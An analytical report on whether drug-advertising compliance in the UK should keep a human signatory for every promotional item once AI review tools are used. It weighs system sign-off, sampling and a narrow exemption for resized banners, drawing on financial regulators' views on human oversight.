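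In the UK, exempting some changes from sign-off would need the least redrafting. Clause 8.1, as published by the PMCPA, is already "subject to the provisions of the supplementary information", so the ABPI could list the exemptions there. Signing off a system instead of each item would need a new kind of certificate, because the current one describes a single item that the signatory has examined.

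### The case for reading everything

The PMCPA requires a signature on every promotional item, and companies that sell AI review tools support that requirement. Aithena's Hank Du told the London conference that "the accountability sits squarely with the person who's signing off the content," according to Reuters Events. Holah (2026), in *From automation to oversight*, predicts that MLR review is unlikely to become fully automatic, because rules differ between countries and many questions have no single right answer. He runs the promotional review business of IQVIA, a company that serves the drug industry.

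A vendor might sell more software by promising to replace signatories, so these statements deserve some credence. But a vendor also benefits if the customer's employee remains accountable for what the software missed.

A better argument for keeping the signature on every item is that a leaflet can wait for it. Du's co-founder, William McCully, said an item takes about 15 days on average to reach customers, and that review takes up half of this. Du added that reviewers spend relatively little of that time actually reviewing. If AI shortens the queues, the half hour a signatory spends on the finished leaflet adds little delay.

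Signing also gives the signatory a reason to refuse. She can tell the marketing team that she cannot certify a leaflet she hasn't read. An employee who reads only a sample of the items under system sign-off has no such reason to hold up the rest.

Removing the signatory has no obvious advocates, but there is an argument for it. The company is liable anyway, and a signatory who accepts whatever the AI passes catches no errors and gives the company somebody to blame. But if no one has the job of judging fairness, an accurate but misleading leaflet could go out without anyone having considered whether it misleads.

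### What the Bank of England and the FSB want

The main support for system sign-off comes from finance. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought overall accountability more important than having a "human in the loop". This term means a person who approves each of a system's decisions.

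In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, returned to the subject in a speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Reuters reported her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). Breeden was talking about software that can trade and make payments. A person cannot approve thousands of trades a second, but a signatory can usually read a leaflet before the company needs it.

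Breeden also said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks. That is closer to exempting certain changes than to letting AI approve everything.

Some of the doubts come from firms that the Bank of England regulates. Its *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. These firms know the practical difficulties, but they would also save money if they needed fewer people to approve decisions. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view, that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt AI agents.

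The FSB's published position is more cautious than the May headline suggests. In its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB suggested human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as whether to approve a health insurance claim. For other uses, it described lighter oversight, in which people step in only when necessary or set the limits within which the AI works. It added that firms and individuals keep "ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring.

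The final guidance, published on 15 October, puts more emphasis on human oversight. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to define when an agent must ask for human approval. A drug company following this advice would probably still have a person read new claims and safety information, and might let software handle minor changes. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover medicine advertising.

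UK financial regulators can also fine or ban a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. *New winds blowing*, an account of an earlier Breeden speech by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Bank hinted at guidance on what those steps might be for AI. The PMCPA can sanction only companies, so an executive who signed for a drug company's AI system would risk much less than a banker in the same position, unless the rules changed.

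### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes a more fundamental criticism of human approval in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, which assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do so reliably. He argues that requiring human oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the person using it.

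In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed. Yet he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors should answer for choosing to use the system.

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would publish a justification showing that the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

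He proposes judging each use by how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved. The table applies these two criteria to medicine advertising. The ratings are an interpretation based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Task | Need for discretion | Trust in the software | Who would decide under Green's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing a certified banner | Low | High, if the company has tested it | Mainly software |
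| Checking a claim against a trial paper | Usually low | Low so far | Mainly people, with AI where research shows that it helps |
| Judging whether a leaflet is fair | High | Low or unknown | People alone |

Green warns that too much human involvement in decisions like the one about the banner could make them worse. But he doesn't generally want algorithms to run alone, so his article is not an argument for removing signatories.

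His argument only partly applies to advertising. He was writing about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, where public approval has a value it wouldn't have for a leaflet. In advertising, a closer equivalent to public approval would be for the company to show the PMCPA its test results before dropping a human check. Certification also predates these AI tools by decades, so nobody introduced it to make them acceptable. It could still serve that purpose if a company bought a poor tool and reassured everyone that a signatory would catch its mistakes.

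The evidence against human reviewers is also mixed. Green himself cites a study in which staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

### Does a signature make people careful if nobody checks?

Signing an item probably does little to make a reviewer more careful, and expecting to be checked seems to matter more. Jeffrey Stephan signed sworn statements without reading them in full, whereas the students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy.

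A signatory who certifies 20 items a week approves about 1,000 a year. The PMCPA took forward only 100 cases from the whole industry in 2025, so she can expect almost none of her certificates to face outside scrutiny.

The company can change this with little effort. A manager could pick one approved item a month and ask the signatory a question that only someone who had read it could answer. If she skims one item in five, the manager has a 93% chance of picking at least one skimmed item within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). A small sample is therefore enough to expose a habit of skimming, if the questions are good.

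### Can an executive answer for items nobody read?

The best reason to make an executive accountable is that she has control over the causes of bad review. She can hire more reviewers, replace the software or delay a launch, whereas a signatory can mostly just refuse to sign. A company could make an executive accountable and still keep the signatory.

The executive's accountability doesn't mean much, though, without evidence about each item. Suppose the AI catches 99% of missing warnings in tests, and a leaflet goes out without its warning about throat swelling. The executive can say that this was the one in 100 her system was expected to miss. But the software might have used last year's label or never received the final file, or an employee might have dismissed its flag. Each cause would need a different fix, and she can't tell from the average which one it was.

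Andrew Devin, an individual respondent, made a similar point about finance in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* (Devin), arguing that general controls do not always show why a firm was justified in relying on a particular AI output. A log of each check would supply much of this evidence, even if no person had read the item. System sign-off therefore requires more complete records than most advocates of "overall accountability" mention.

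The executive should also be independent of the sales targets. Someone responsible for both the checking system and the launch date has a reason to accept a weak test result.

### Does sampling protect patients from one serious error?

If one of the company's 1,000 items is a leaflet that lacks the throat-swelling warning, and people read a random 100 items before release, there is a 90% chance that the leaflet is not among them. To be 95% sure of including it, the company would have to have people read 950 items.

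Under system sign-off, patients depend mainly on how well the AI detects missing warnings. The sample, like Utah's monthly checks, mainly shows whether the system has started to go wrong.

Sampling is less risky if people read every item with a new claim or new safety information and sample only the repeats. But if most of a company's items are new, people will still have to read nearly all of them.

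Full reading is also limited by time. If a signatory has time to read only half of her items carefully, and careful reading finds 70% of errors, she will find about 35% of all errors. She would find more by hurrying through every item, unless hurrying cut her sensitivity by more than half. Giving her enough time to read every item carefully would be better than either.

System sign-off also carries an industry-wide risk. *Response to Consultation*, by the consultancy MSP Advisory, warned the FSB that if firms rely on the same AI for their controls, those controls could fail together. Signatories at ten drug companies would tend to miss different things, but if all ten companies bought the same checking tool and it could not read a certain kind of chart, they might all publish the same kind of mistake.

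### Who trains the next signatories?

Signatories learn by doing the work that AI is best suited to take over. McCully, a former signatory, told the London audience that people gain experience as reviewers before they are ready to take responsibility for sign-off. He expects future roles to involve more campaign strategy, supervision of AI and difficult decisions about risk.

That describes the senior job but doesn't explain how anyone would become good at it. Du recalled an item that had passed several rounds of review and was close to approval when somebody asked whether it should be promotional at all. A trainee who has only cleared an AI system's flags may never learn to ask that kind of question.

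Keeping the signature on every item does not solve this problem. If AI removes 95% of the errors before a junior reviewer sees the draft, she gets a twentieth of the practice at finding them, whoever signs it. The shortage of trained signatories would take years to appear, because companies can keep hiring people who trained before AI, and each company has a reason to let the others pay for training.

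Du thinks AI can teach as well as check, by explaining to writers why something in their material is wrong and how to fix it. This might reduce routine mistakes, but the experiments on AI explanations suggest that people also accept confident explanations that are wrong.

Companies could replace the lost practice with deliberate training. A trainee might spend two hours a week on old drafts with known errors, finding what she can before seeing the answers. This could teach her more than ordinary junior review, where she seldom learns what she missed. It would take about 100 hours a year for each trainee, and the company would have to protect that time when the review queue was long.

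### A banner in a new size

Resized banners are probably the best items to exempt first. Suppose a signatory has certified a 300 × 250 pixel online banner for the blood-pressure tablet, and the marketing team wants it in other sizes.

Given the PMCPA's guidance on layouts and screens, a cautious UK company would still get a separate certificate for each size.

PAAB, the Canadian board that reviews drug advertising, already separates simple resizing from other changes. Its *Small Space Ads* guidance lets companies treat a proportional resize as an "FYI" if nothing else changes, unless the smaller size makes risk information hard to read. PAAB had noticed that banners often appeared smaller online than in the files it reviewed. It now views them at full scale on a 15-inch monitor and suggests a minimum text size of 14 points.

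The next table applies those two tests to the certified banner, assuming that its smallest text is 14 points.

| New size in pixels | Same proportions? | Smallest text | Could software clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 × 280 | Yes | About 15.7 points | Yes |
| 150 × 125 | Yes | 7 points | No, the text is too small |
| 728 × 90 | No | Depends on the new layout | No |
| 160 × 600 | No | Depends on the new layout | No |

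The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a designer has to rearrange the banner to fit a long strip or a tall column. Rearranging it could move the side-effect text into a corner or shrink it relative to the headline, so a signatory should look at the result.

An exemption would be defensible under these conditions:

1. The signatory certifies the original and approves a range of sizes, after looking at the smallest and the largest.
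2. A program makes each new size from the certified file, and a separate program confirms that the words, pictures, links and timing of every frame are unchanged.
3. The second program also confirms that all text stays above the minimum size when the banner appears on the web page.
4. The banner runs only on websites that the company has approved for health professionals, since the same banner on a public site would break UK law.
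5. The company has tested the programs with planted faults, such as a missing frame, a broken link or an altered dose.
6. The programs record every resize, and a person outside marketing looks at a sample of the banners as they appear online.

Testing for a missing frame is important because online banners often show their text in stages. According to PMCPA's *The provision of Adverse Event Reporting statements in relation to digital materials*, advice written under an earlier Code, the frames form a single advertisement, and the statement telling readers how to report side effects must be an integral part of it. A program that compared only the first frame could pass a banner that had lost this statement.

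Ordinary software can resize an image and compare two files, so none of these steps needs a language model. McCully's more ambitious idea, that AI could update advertisements automatically when the label changes, would not qualify, because someone would have to decide whether a new side effect changed the balance of the whole item.

The exemption would save a modest amount of time, about 17 hours a year if the company makes 200 such banners annually and each takes a signatory five minutes. It would also spare her items that almost never contain an error, which are the ones she is most likely to approve without looking.

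The company should agree in advance what would suspend or end the exemption.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The label changes, or the original's certificate expires | Stop using all sizes until a signatory has re-examined the original |
| Somebody finds an error in the original | Withdraw the original and every size made from it |
| The company updates either program | A signatory checks each new banner until the company has repeated the tests |
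| A released banner has altered wording or unreadable safety information | Suspend the exemption and recheck every banner released under it |
| A team uses the exemption for a cropped picture or a new layout | Suspend that team's use of it and find out why the software passed the banner |

One altered or unreadable banner is enough to suspend the exemption because a program that makes a mistake once may have made it on every similar banner. The signatory or the compliance department should be able to suspend it, and the marketing team should not be able to restore it. If a company repeatedly stretched the definition of a resize, the PMCPA could require it to go back to certifying every size.
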